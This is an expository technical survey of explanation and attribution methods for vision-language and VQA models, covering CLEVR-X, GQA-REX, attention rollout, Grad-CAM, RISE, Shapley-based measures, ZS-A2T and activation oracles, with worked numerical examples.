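When an operation only narrows down the previous output, the explanation uses the narrower one, so the red cube drops out.

The second step is a relevance filter, which selects the properties to mention. It keeps those that appear in the question: purple and metallic for the ball, and cyan for the counted object, a cylinder. It drops the cylinder's size and material but keeps its shape, because the sentence needs a noun. The filter also keeps any property the question asks for, such as an object's size.

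The third step fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "There is a cyan cylinder to the right of the purple metallic ball." Salewski and colleagues varied the templates, the order of the objects and some of the words (such as "box" for "cube"), and kept up to ten versions per question.

CLEVR-X contains 3.6 million explanations for 850,000 image-question pairs, with a vocabulary of only 96 words, compared with more than 10,000 in VQA-X. The CLEVR-X explanations are correct by construction. They are also complete, meaning that someone could answer the question from the explanation without seeing the picture. For counting questions, the reader must assume that the explanation lists every matching object. Without that assumption, a mention of one cyan cylinder would not be enough to support the answer "1".

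Salewski and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the sentences. Across two tasks, 134 crowd workers chose between two explanations at a time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first task, the alternative was a grammatical version of the same explanation with at least one necessary object missing, and workers picked the complete one 92.19% of the time. In the second, the alternative came from the same question family but did not match the picture, and workers picked the relevant one 92.52% of the time.

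Workers had the most trouble with "compare-integer" questions, such as whether there are more cubes than red balls. They judged completeness correctly only 77% of the time on these questions. One possible reason is that an incomplete explanation can still justify the answer. If a scene has four cubes and one red ball, a sentence that lists only three of the cubes still supports "yes". The study is mainly evidence that people can read the explanations, since the program generates them in a way that makes them true.

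### Two models and two rankings

Salewski and colleagues trained two existing models, PJ-X and FM (Faithful Multimodal), on CLEVR-X. PJ-X writes its reason after choosing an answer. FM, which appears as FME in the e-ViL results, comes from *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2018). Wu and Mooney designed it to base its explanation on the objects that influenced its answer. The part that writes the explanation receives the image features that the answering part attended to.

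FM also learns from only some of the human explanations. It scores the objects in an image once for the answer and once for the human explanation, using Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of an image contributes to an output. If the two sets of scores differ too much, FM does not train on that explanation. About 30% of the human explanations in the VQA-X training set could not be traced to the objects behind the model's answer. According to Wu and Mooney, either these explanations did not match the model's reasons or FM had failed to connect their words with the right objects.

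On CLEVR-X, PJ-X wrote better explanations and FM gave better answers.

| | Answer accuracy | METEOR, correct answers only | Accuracy × METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 63.0% | 58.9 | 37.1 |
| FM | 80.3% | 52.5 | 42.2 |

The two models' METEOR scores cover different questions, because Salewski and colleagues followed e-ViL in scoring explanations only where the answer was right. PJ-X was scored on about 94,000 questions and FM on about 120,000. If the additional questions that FM answered correctly were harder, they may have lowered its score. PJ-X's score fell from 64.9 on questions with no spatial step to 62.1 on those with three. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered correctly, which must be at least 43% of the test set.

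The last column of the table is not in the CLEVR-X paper. It multiplies the two published figures, in the same way as e-ViL's overall score:

PJ-X: 0.630 × 58.9 = 37.1

FM: 0.803 × 52.5 = 42.2

This reverses the ranking, as it does for the paper's other three word-overlap scores. Salewski and colleagues used a similar rule when choosing which trained version of each model to keep, treating explanations of wrong answers as empty text. The size of PJ-X's lead on explanations is also uncertain because Sieker and colleagues later tried and failed to replicate its CLEVR-X results.

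Even when the correct explanation is known, word overlap with it is an imperfect test of truth. PJ-X answered that a scene contained a small matte cube when it had none, and wrote an explanation consistent with that answer. The false explanation shares most of its words with the correct one, so its METEOR score is 76.9, well above PJ-X's average for correct answers, although its BLEU-4 score is zero.

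Scores also depend on how many reference explanations are available. A model that writes "tiny" loses points if the only reference contains "small". Salewski and colleagues scored PJ-X against between one and ten references per question. BLEU-4, the four-word version of BLEU, needed almost three references to reach 95% of its final value. CIDEr reached 95.7% with one reference, perhaps because it gives less weight to common words.

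VQA-X has about three reference explanations per test question, but e-SNLI-VE has only one, so BLEU-4 may be unreliable on e-SNLI-VE. Photos probably need more references than CLEVR scenes, because a photo often allows several good reasons for the same answer.

### From synthetic scenes to photos

In *REX*, Chen and Zhao (2022) applied the same idea to photos. They started from GQA, a VQA dataset that includes a scene graph for each photo and a program for each question. They reduced GQA's 127 types of operation to 12 and wrote templates for each. For the question "Is the plate on the table both dirty and silver?", their software selects the table, finds the plate on it, checks both properties and combines the results. The explanation is that the plate is dirty but not silver.

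The resulting dataset, GQA-REX, contains 1,040,830 explanations. Each explanation uses pointers to regions of the photo in place of object names, so a computer can compare the regions a model selects with the correct ones. Chen and Zhao built a model that matches words to regions directly. It scored 68.0 for selecting the right regions, compared with 33.5 for a version that used FM's method of writing explanations. Explanations from Chen and Zhao's model included the correct colour 56% of the time, but the correct relation between objects only 29% of the time.

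Learning to explain also raised accuracy on GQA's test questions, from 56.4% to 57.8%. The two tasks evidently use some of the same information, but the gain does not show that the model answers by following the steps in its explanation. GQA's explanations are less certain to be correct than those in CLEVR-X, because people labelled the photos after they were taken, and a missing or wrong label can make an explanation wrong.

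### Explanations that a computer can check

Another approach is to express a model's explanation in formal logic, so that a computer can check whether the conclusion follows from the stated reasons. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) did this for chest X-ray reports in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*. A VLM writes a report with findings, such as a blunted angle at the edge of the lung, and diagnoses, such as fluid around the lung. A language model translates the findings into true-or-false statements, treating anything the report leaves out as false. The same convention makes the counting explanations in CLEVR-X complete.

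A program called Z3 then combines the findings with medical rules that clinicians have reviewed. It searches for a case in which the findings and rules hold but the diagnosis is false. If there is no such case, the diagnosis follows. Singh and colleagues define two scores, where D is the set of diagnoses in the report and E is the set that follows from the findings:

soundness = |E ∩ D| / |D|

completeness = |E ∩ D| / |E|

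Seven VLMs had average soundness between 96% and 99% and completeness between 84% and 97%. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest soundness, but it left out about 13% of the diagnoses that followed from its own findings. The soundness figures need some caution because, by the paper's definition, they should equal precision, yet precision for the same reports ranges from 47% to 94%.

Singh and colleagues compared the reports with the true diagnoses and found that deleting diagnoses that did not follow from the findings made the reports more precise but also removed some correct diagnoses. For MedGemma-27B, precision rose by 17.8 points on one dataset and 0.2 on another, while the share of true diagnoses that its reports included fell by 3.3 and 6.0 points. The check takes the written findings as given, so if the VLM reports a blunted angle that is not in the X-ray, Z3 will still approve the diagnosis.

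*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts. One rule identifies a green metallic sweat bee by its green head and thorax and the pollen on its hind legs, as long as its body isn't fuzzy and those legs don't have dense hair. The paper's system, FLUENT, takes an image classifier's label, predicts which features are present, and selects the rule that best fits both, allowing for the usual error rates of these predictions.

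On synthetic images, where the correct rule is known, FLUENT found it up to 96.7% of the time. One classifier correctly classified only 39.0% of these images, but the rules that FLUENT selected for it pointed to the right class 85.3% of the time. For many images, then, the rule supported a class that the classifier had not chosen, so it cannot have been the classifier's reason. Mirhaji and colleagues state that FLUENT does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning.

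On bee photos, the selected rules were less accurate than the classifier's own labels in all 12 versions the researchers tested, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. The photos also lacked individually verified explanations. The researchers gave every bee in a group the same list of features, whether or not those features were visible.

Asking a model to write formal explanations can also lower its accuracy. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, gave four VLMs a few labelled images and asked them to classify another. The models gave either the label alone or the label with one of four kinds of explanation: a short text, a list of visual features, if-then rules, or axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining classes. Average accuracy fell at each step in that order, from 93.8% with the label alone to 90.1% with axioms.

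| | Label only | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 95.1% | 83.0% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 88.5% | 88.9% |

Most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest of the three models whose size is public. Without it, the average falls by less than one point. The results show that formal explanations can make some models' answers worse, but not that they generally do.

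The axioms were also poor explanations. A judge model rated their logical coherence 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.84 for short texts. They scored almost as well as the texts on avoiding false claims about the image, so the models seem to have produced the right format without enough relevant content. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues left automatic checking with the axioms to future work.

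### The program's steps and the model's steps

A model may reach the answer differently from the CLEVR program. Suppose the scene with the purple ball no longer contains the cyan cube on the left. A model could then get the correct answer, 1, by counting all the cyan objects without locating the ball. The CLEVR-X explanation, which mentions the ball, would still be correct and complete, but it would not be faithful if this model wrote it.

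Johnson and colleagues found that such shortcuts are common in CLEVR. In one scene, the question is about the colour of the cube behind the cylinder, but both cubes are brown, so a model can ignore the cylinder. They searched for the shortest program that gave the right answer to each question. On questions about an object's properties, accuracy fell as this shortest program got longer, but was unrelated to the length of the original program. The models may therefore have skipped steps that the scene made unnecessary.

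The greyscale experiment by Sieker and colleagues provides more direct evidence that training on CLEVR-X does not make explanations faithful. One of their models, NLX-GPT, had been trained on CLEVR-X in colour. When asked whether there were more large yellow shiny objects than metal things, it answered "yes" and mentioned a large yellow shiny cylinder, although it had no information about colour. The answer was also impossible, because every shiny object in CLEVR is metal.

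For photos, researchers can test an explanation by changing the parts of the photo it mentions. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) applies this test to 120 examples and reports substantial gaps in faithfulness.

Synthetic scenes allow another kind of test, in which researchers train models to use different strategies. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. In one dataset, some red squares are always elsewhere in the grid, so a model that ignores the circle will count too many. In the other, every red square is left of the circle, so counting all the red squares always gives the right answer.

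Belsare and colleagues trained two identically designed models, one on each dataset, and both reached nearly perfect accuracy on their own data. The first had to use position, while the second could rely on the shortcut. A model that checked positions would also succeed on the second dataset, so the test works only if the second model actually learned the shortcut. If it did, a faithful explanation method should give different results for the two models. Widely used methods for attributing an answer to parts of the image and question failed to distinguish them.

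## Attention and attribution maps

Some of the attribution methods that Belsare and colleagues tested use the model's attention weights or gradients, while others change the input and record what happens to the output. Two heatmaps of the same photo can therefore measure different things.

### Attention rollout

The attention weights of a single late layer do not reliably show where information came from, because by then each token carries information from many others. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one map from the output back to the input.

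Each layer of a transformer runs several attention steps in parallel, called heads. Let W be the layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, so that row i holds the weights that token i puts on every token. Rollout mixes W equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the skip connection that carries each token's own content forward:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I.

It then multiplies these matrices layer by layer. If R₁ = A₁ is the map after the first layer, the map after layer l is

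R_l = A_l · R_(l−1).

In an invented example, a network has two layers and three tokens: a patch showing a surfboard, a patch of water, and an answer token from which the network predicts its answer.

| Token and layer | Attention to board, water, answer | After mixing with the skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| Board, layer 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| Water, layer 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
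| Answer, layer 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| Answer, layer 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

The rollout scores for the answer token are

board: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38

water: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

answer: 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

In layer 2, the answer token puts three times as much weight on the water as on the board. Rollout still ranks the board higher, because the water and answer tokens both took in information from the board in layer 1.

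Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one input word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. These effects had an average correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment classifier, they used gradients for the comparison instead, and the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and only 0.13 for rollout.

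Rollout uses only the attention weights, ignoring the values they multiply and everything that happens between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as describing propagation through attention, not how the network's internal state changes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that the map does not depend on which class scores highest, so a photo gets the same map for "surfing" as for "swimming".

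Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased towards the start of the sequence in generative models, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model with image input and found large artefacts at the last two image patches.

### Gradients, masks and Shapley values

Grad-CAM produces a map for one particular answer. It starts from a layer that represents the image as a stack of grids, each of which responds to some visual feature. For each grid, it calculates how much the answer's score would change if the activations changed slightly. The average of these gradients becomes the grid's weight:

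map = ReLU(α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + …),

where F₁ is the first grid, α₁ is its average gradient, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one grid responds to board shapes and has a weight of 0.5 for "surfing", and another responds to swimming caps and has a weight of −0.2. A patch with activations of 2 and 1 scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A patch with activations of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes zero. The weights for "swimming" would be different, and so would the map. However, gradients describe only small changes. If the model is already certain, the gradient can be close to zero even at the patch that made it certain.

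RISE needs only the model's output. It hides random parts of the image, records the answer's score each time, and gives each patch the average score of the images in which that patch was visible. *AnswerMap* (2026) reports that each map takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the model.

For a photo with only two patches, the scores for "surfing" might be as follows.

| Visible patches | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
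| Water | 0.3 |
| Board | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If RISE uses each combination equally often, the board gets (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85 and the water gets (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.60. The water's score is high partly because the board was also visible in one of the two images that showed the water.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, correct for this. They credit each patch with the change it makes when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the patches could be added:

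board: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.65

water: ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.8)] = 0.15.

The two values add up to 0.80, which is how much the score rises when both patches appear. The same calculation works for words, so it can divide the credit for one answer among patches and words. But the number of combinations doubles with each added patch or word, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample.

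### How much comes from the text

Shapley values make it possible to ask how much a VLM relies on text and how much on the image. MM-SHAP adds up the absolute values for each:

text share = Φ_text / (Φ_text + Φ_image),

where Φ_text is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of all text tokens and Φ_image is the sum for all image patches. If two words contribute 0.45 and 0.15 and two patches contribute 0.30 and −0.10, the text share is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40) = 60%. The patch that lowered the score counts too, because the model used it.

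CC-SHAP compares the contributions behind an answer with those behind its explanation. It is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, so the closer it is to 1, the more alike they are. Suppose the board patch contributes 0.2 to the answer and the word "sport" 0.8, and for the explanation these numbers are reversed. Then

CC-SHAP = (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.47.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied both measures to four generative VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. The results below are for 100 questions from a VQA dataset, with explanations that the models wrote after answering.

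| | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

Text contributed more than the image in every case, but the image contributed more to explanations than to answers. The pattern was similar when the models reasoned before answering, with text contributing between 61% and 83% to the reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that barely used the image to answer would use it to explain the answer. The model may have invented a justification from what was in the image. But even a faithful explanation should differ somewhat from the answer in how much it uses the image, because a sentence about a man riding a wave needs more visual detail than the word "surfing".

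Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency. It doesn't check whether the explanation names the inputs that mattered. An explanation could be based on the same patches and words as the answer and still misdescribe their role.

The image can still matter when the text share is 85%. mPLUG-Owl3 had that share and answered 86% of the questions correctly. The text includes the question and the instructions, which any model needs to answer properly. The share may also depend on how finely the image is divided. Parcalabescu and Frank mostly used 36 patches, to match the length of the text. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest had both the lowest text share for answers and the highest CC-SHAP.

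### Maps for each generated word

When a model generates text, the parts of the image that matter can change from word to word, and researchers have designed several attribution methods for this. TAM (Token Activation Map, 2025) compares the final layer's representation of each image patch with the generated word and subtracts an estimate of the interference caused by earlier words. DEX-AR combines gradients of the attention weights across layers and heads. EAGLE searches for image regions that are sufficient or necessary for the chosen words, without using the model's internals.

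Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) argue in *WISH* that only some attention heads matter for a given word. For each head, their method estimates how much the word's score would fall if the head could no longer attend to the image. It then keeps the heads with the largest estimated effect and combines their maps. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, WISH kept 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. Wahba and colleagues checked the selection by blocking heads in six VLMs. Blocking the heads chosen by WISH affected the word more than blocking those chosen by five other criteria.

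Wahba and colleagues also found that the map for "a" in "a horse" can highlight the horse before the model has written the noun. TAM's evaluation penalises maps that highlight parts of the image for words like "a", on the assumption that such words have no visual evidence. If the finding is right, this rule can lower the score of a faithful map because the map looks implausible to people.

*AnswerMap* introduces a method that needs only the probabilities of the model's first answer token, and demonstrates it on GPT-6-sol, a closed model. The method divides the image into eight rows and eight columns, then uses 16 queries to show the model each strip alone and ask whether it contains the target object. A cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. If two matching objects are in different rows and columns, the map also highlights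 the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

An older method, occlusion, greys out one cell of the image at a time, so it measures whether a cell is necessary. If a board and a wave were each enough for the answer "surfing", both would score zero, because hiding one leaves the other visible. *AnswerMap* measures whether a strip is sufficient, so both would score highly.

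### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied language models on a range of tasks and found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different attention weights that led to equivalent predictions. If two contradictory maps fit the same prediction, it is hard to see how either could be the reason for it.

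In the attention formula, a token's contribution depends on both its weight and its value vector. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 adds nothing, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. If two patches have the same value, swapping their weights doesn't change the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the claim depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Training normally produces the attention weights together with the rest of the network, so finding other weights that give the same output does not show that the learned ones are meaningless. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform attention and a check on how much the weights vary between training runs. They could find misleading alternative weights, but these did badly on a simple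 diagnostic. They argued that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless for explanation.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raised a more practical objection. Researchers already have methods designed to find the input tokens that mattered most, such as those based on gradients, and it is unclear why they should prefer attention for this purpose.

These papers were about language models, and both 2019 papers predate today's VLMs. *AnswerMap* tests maps on Qwen3-VL-4B in two ways. In the first test, the model points to an object, and the score (AUC) is the probability that a map ranks the cell the model pointed to above a random cell, so chance is 0.5. In the second, which uses questions about text in photos, the researchers grey out the eight cells out of 64 that a map scores highest and count how many correct answers change.

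| Map | Agreement with pointing (AUC) | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% |
| T-MM (gradient-weighted attention) | 0.656 | 36.8% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% |

Rollout did about as well as a random map. According to *AnswerMap*, much of the attention goes to "sinks", tokens that attract weight regardless of the question. The pointing test favours AnswerMap, since both involve asking the model where something is. On the deletion test, which is fairer, occlusion came within one percentage point of AnswerMap for the three other models.

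Attention performed better in other results. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the best layer's attention reached an AUC of 0.634. *VisionQ* used attention from layers selected for visual grounding and found that it separated regions containing the evidence for an answer from the rest of the image, with a score of 0.84 on a similar scale. This shows that the attention fell on relevant regions, but not that the answer depended on it.

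*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested whether a VLM's answers depend on the image regions it attends to, using a model with a dedicated component for locating visual evidence. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5% when the regions this component attended to were hidden, but only to 77.7% when the same number of random regions were hidden. So attention can identify parts of the image that the answer depends on, at least in a model designed to use it that way.

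*Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song et al., 2026) may help to reconcile these findings. According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input, and that often none of the attended regions is necessary on its own. An average over many images would hide this variation. Anyone using an attention map as an explanation therefore needs to test it on the model and kind of question at hand.

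### Effects that need both image and text

Agarwal objects to explaining the image and the text separately, whatever the method. In one of the paper's examples, a model receives a chest X-ray and a clinical note and diagnoses pneumonia. A heatmap highlights cloudy areas of the lung, and a separate map of the note highlights "cough". Together, the maps suggest that the model combined the X-ray and the note, but it may have relied on the word "cough" alone.

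An invented example shows that this is a real gap. Each photo shows a red or a blue surfboard, and each question is either "Is the board red?" or "Is the board blue?", with all four combinations equally common. Neither the photo nor the question alone gives a clue to the answer. When the board is red and the question is about red, a good model gives "yes" a score of 1.0 if it sees both inputs and 0.5 if either or both are hidden. The table compares this model with two other possible models.

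| | Neither input | Image only | Text only | Both | Shapley value, image | Shapley value, text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Adds up separate clues | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Needs only one of them | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

All three models have a text share of 50%. The last column tells them apart:

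interaction = score with both − score with image only − score with text only + score with neither.

For the model that needs both inputs, this is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. Agarwal is therefore right that separate contributions can miss how the inputs combine. Calculating the contributions jointly, as Shapley values do, does not solve this if the result is still one number for each input.

Agarwal's proposed tests have a related weakness because they keep or remove the important parts of only one input at a time. A model that adds up separate clues might score 0 with neither input, 0.5 with either one and 1.0 with both. It would lose 0.5 when either input is removed, just like the model that needs both. Only the score with neither input distinguishes the two models. Agarwal's paper relies on illustrations and does not test how often separate maps mislead in practice. *Foundations of Multisensory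 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes EMAP, an earlier attempt to measure interactions, which separates additive contributions from those that depend on a combination of inputs.

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) provide a more systematic test in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*. When the question was "Is there a tennis racket?", hiding the region that people had marked as the racket hardly changed the model's confidence in some cases. The model could apparently rely on the text, so a correct map looked unfaithful in a deletion test. Ky and colleagues ranked attribution methods by deleting and restoring parts of the image, then again using the text. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

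Their alternative score applies the interaction formula to the patches and words that a method ranks highest, starting with a few and adding more in steps until all are included. They tested eight methods on three VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The attention-based methods did best, with 0.102 for AttnLRP and 0.101 for rollout. TAM and LLaVA-CAM, both made for VLMs, scored 0.081. A random ranking scored 0.073. The differences between methods are small compared with the standard deviations across examples, which were 0.10 to 0.14.

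Rollout came close to the top here, although it did no better than chance in the deletion test of *AnswerMap*. The two studies used different models and questions, and they measured different things. Ky and colleagues score the ranking of words as well as patches, so rollout may have gained from picking the right words. *AnswerMap* tests only whether rollout finds the right part of the image. Neither result supports calling rollout faithful without specifying what it should be faithful to.

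### What a location leaves out

At best, an attribution map shows which parts of the input influenced the output, and Shapley values add how much each part contributed. If the map for "surfing" highlights the board, the model may have recognised a surfboard, or it may respond the same way to any bright shape on blue water.

*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where a VLM attends to the right region but its text gives the wrong attribute. The paper takes this as a sign that the model generates a plausible story that overrides what it attended to. The model could also have misread the region, and the attention map would be the same in either case.

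*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often focus on the relevant evidence even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that evidence in the input improved the answers, so at least some of the errors came from how the model used the evidence rather than from a failure to find it.

A sharply focused attention map also does not mean that the answer is likely to be right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, measured how concentrated attention was in three families of VLMs and found almost no correlation with correctness (0.001). Yet masking the top 30% of patches by attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so the models did need information from those patches. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), which used the same three families, trained a classifier on 11 features of the attention maps to predict whether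 an answer was correct. It was right 52% to 55% of the time, close to chance. A more complex classifier did better in a separate test, scoring 0.725 where chance is 0.5, so attention holds some information about errors, but a person could not easily see it in a heatmap.

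## Turning attention maps into sentences

A heatmap shows only where a VQA model attended in an image. *Zero-shot Translation of Attention Patterns in VQA Models to Natural Language* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2023) presents ZS-A2T (zero-shot attention-to-text), a method that uses a language model to write a sentence about those parts of the image. It combines two existing models and needs no further training.

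### How ZS-A2T chooses each word

The VQA model is ALBEF, which has separate encoders for images and text. After ALBEF answers a question, ZS-A2T applies a version of attention rollout that also follows attention from the question's words to the image. This gives each part of the image a score. ZS-A2T keeps the parts above a fixed threshold and blanks out the rest:

masked image = M × I,

where I is the image and M is 1 where the score exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere.

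The language model is OPT, with 6.7 billion parameters, and it never receives the image. Its prompt contains the question and ALBEF's answer, for example "Answer and Explain: What is the man doing? The answer is surfing because". ZS-A2T then builds the sentence one token at a time:

1. It takes the 45 next tokens that OPT considers most probable.
2. For each of these candidates, OPT completes the sentence up to the first full stop.
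3. ALBEF's encoders embed the masked image and each completed sentence. A softmax with a scale factor of 100 turns their cosine similarities into matching scores.
4. ZS-A2T picks the candidate with the highest total:

total = OPT's probability + 0.7 × matching score.

Suppose the sentence so far is "he is" and there are only three candidates. All the probabilities and similarities here are invented.

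| Candidate | Completed sentence | OPT's probability | Cosine similarity | Matching score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | he is wearing a wetsuit. | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.047 | 0.43 |
| having | he is having fun. | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| riding | he is riding a wave. | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.946 | 0.91 |

OPT alone would have continued with "wearing", but the match with the image changes the choice to "riding". With only two candidates, a gap of 0.01 in similarity would outweigh a gap of 0.32 in OPT's probability.

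Earlier captioning methods of this kind used CLIP to match text to images. Salewski and colleagues instead used ALBEF's own encoders, so that the text would not reflect how another model represents the image. They did not fully achieve this, because the layers that make the image and text embeddings comparable come from a version of ALBEF without the VQA training.

### Results on VQA-X

No dataset contains correct translations of attention maps, so Salewski and colleagues compared the generated sentences with the human explanations in VQA-X. As baselines, they adapted four captioning methods and gave them the question and the correct answer. The best of these, Socratic Models, prompts OPT with the names of things that CLIP detects in the image. They also included NLX-GPT, which was trained on about 31,000 VQA-X examples, to show how well a trained model performs.

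| | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic Models | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| ZS-A2T | 38.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| ZS-A2T with five examples in the prompt | 49.6 | 15.3 | 12.4 |
| NLX-GPT | 89.2 | 20.3 | 18.3 |

SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in two sentences. ZS-A2T had almost twice the CIDEr score of Socratic Models but was only 0.4 points ahead on SPICE, so its advantage may lie more in wording than in content. Some of the gain from the five examples also came from style, since the sentences then followed the dataset's habits more closely, such as starting with "the" or "there".

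### How much comes from the attention map

If ZS-A2T translates attention, its sentences should depend on the attention map. Salewski and colleagues tested this by changing one component at a time.

| Version | CIDEr on VQA-X |
|---|---|
| Standard ZS-A2T | 38.1 |
| Whole image instead of the masked one | 37.6 |
| RISE map instead of attention rollout | 33.5 |
| Maps from five relatives of Grad-CAM | 30.1 to 33.0 |
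| OPT with 1.3 billion parameters | 28.9 |
| Each candidate scored without completing the sentence | 28.2 |
| No instruction to answer and explain | 21.6 |
| OPT with 125 million parameters | 18.5 |

Masking the image added only 0.5 points, and SPICE was slightly higher with the whole image (10.8 versus 10.5). The instruction "Answer and Explain" added 16.5 points, and the largest OPT model scored about twice as high as the smallest.

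According to Salewski and colleagues, RISE and the Grad-CAM methods scored lower because they are worse at finding the relevant regions. But they also scored lower than using the whole image with no map, which scored 37.6. A poor mask evidently harms the text, and even the best one hardly improves it. Scores were also worse when a small scale factor nearly switched off the matching, so the sentences do depend on what is in the picture. There is little sign, however, that they depend on where ALBEF attended.

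Salewski and colleagues suggest two reasons. ALBEF may have reasoned wrongly in ways that attention rollout failed to locate, or OPT may have produced a common-sense justification from the question and answer alone. In one of their examples, the justification is that a person is tired, which is plausible but refers to nothing visible. In experiments by Marasović and colleagues, GPT-2 had written similar justifications without the picture.

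Results on GQA-REX provide some evidence that the attended regions matter. ALBEF answered only 57.9% of the dataset's questions correctly. ZS-A2T's CIDEr score rose from 113.5 to 122.8 when OPT always received the correct answer, and it was 136.5 on the questions that ALBEF had answered correctly. Salewski and colleagues conclude that a good translation also requires ALBEF to select the right regions. However, the questions ALBEF answered correctly may have been easier to explain.

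Salewski and colleagues do not claim that the sentences are explanations. Describing an attended region is a different task from giving reasons for an answer, and they acknowledge that using a pre-trained language model makes it hard to measure how faithful the sentences are to ALBEF. Their scores measure overlap with human explanations, so a sentence that OPT generated from common sense could score well.

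### Models that answer questions about activations

Later methods work directly from activations, the vectors a network computes between input and output. One approach is to train a language model to accept these vectors as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the model under study was following, and others were questions about which words came before or after the point where the activation was recorded.

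The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" If h is the describing model's own vector at the placeholder and v is the activation, the method replaces h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

This rescales v to the length of h before adding it, so activations of any size have a similar influence.

The describing model's own knowledge causes the same difficulty as OPT's does in ZS-A2T. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined two earlier methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country has. A version of Llama 3.1 trained to interpret activations answered 64% correctly, and the ordinary Llama 3.1 also scored 64% when given the text and no activations. A high score on these questions therefore does not show that a method has found anything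 in the activations beyond the text itself.

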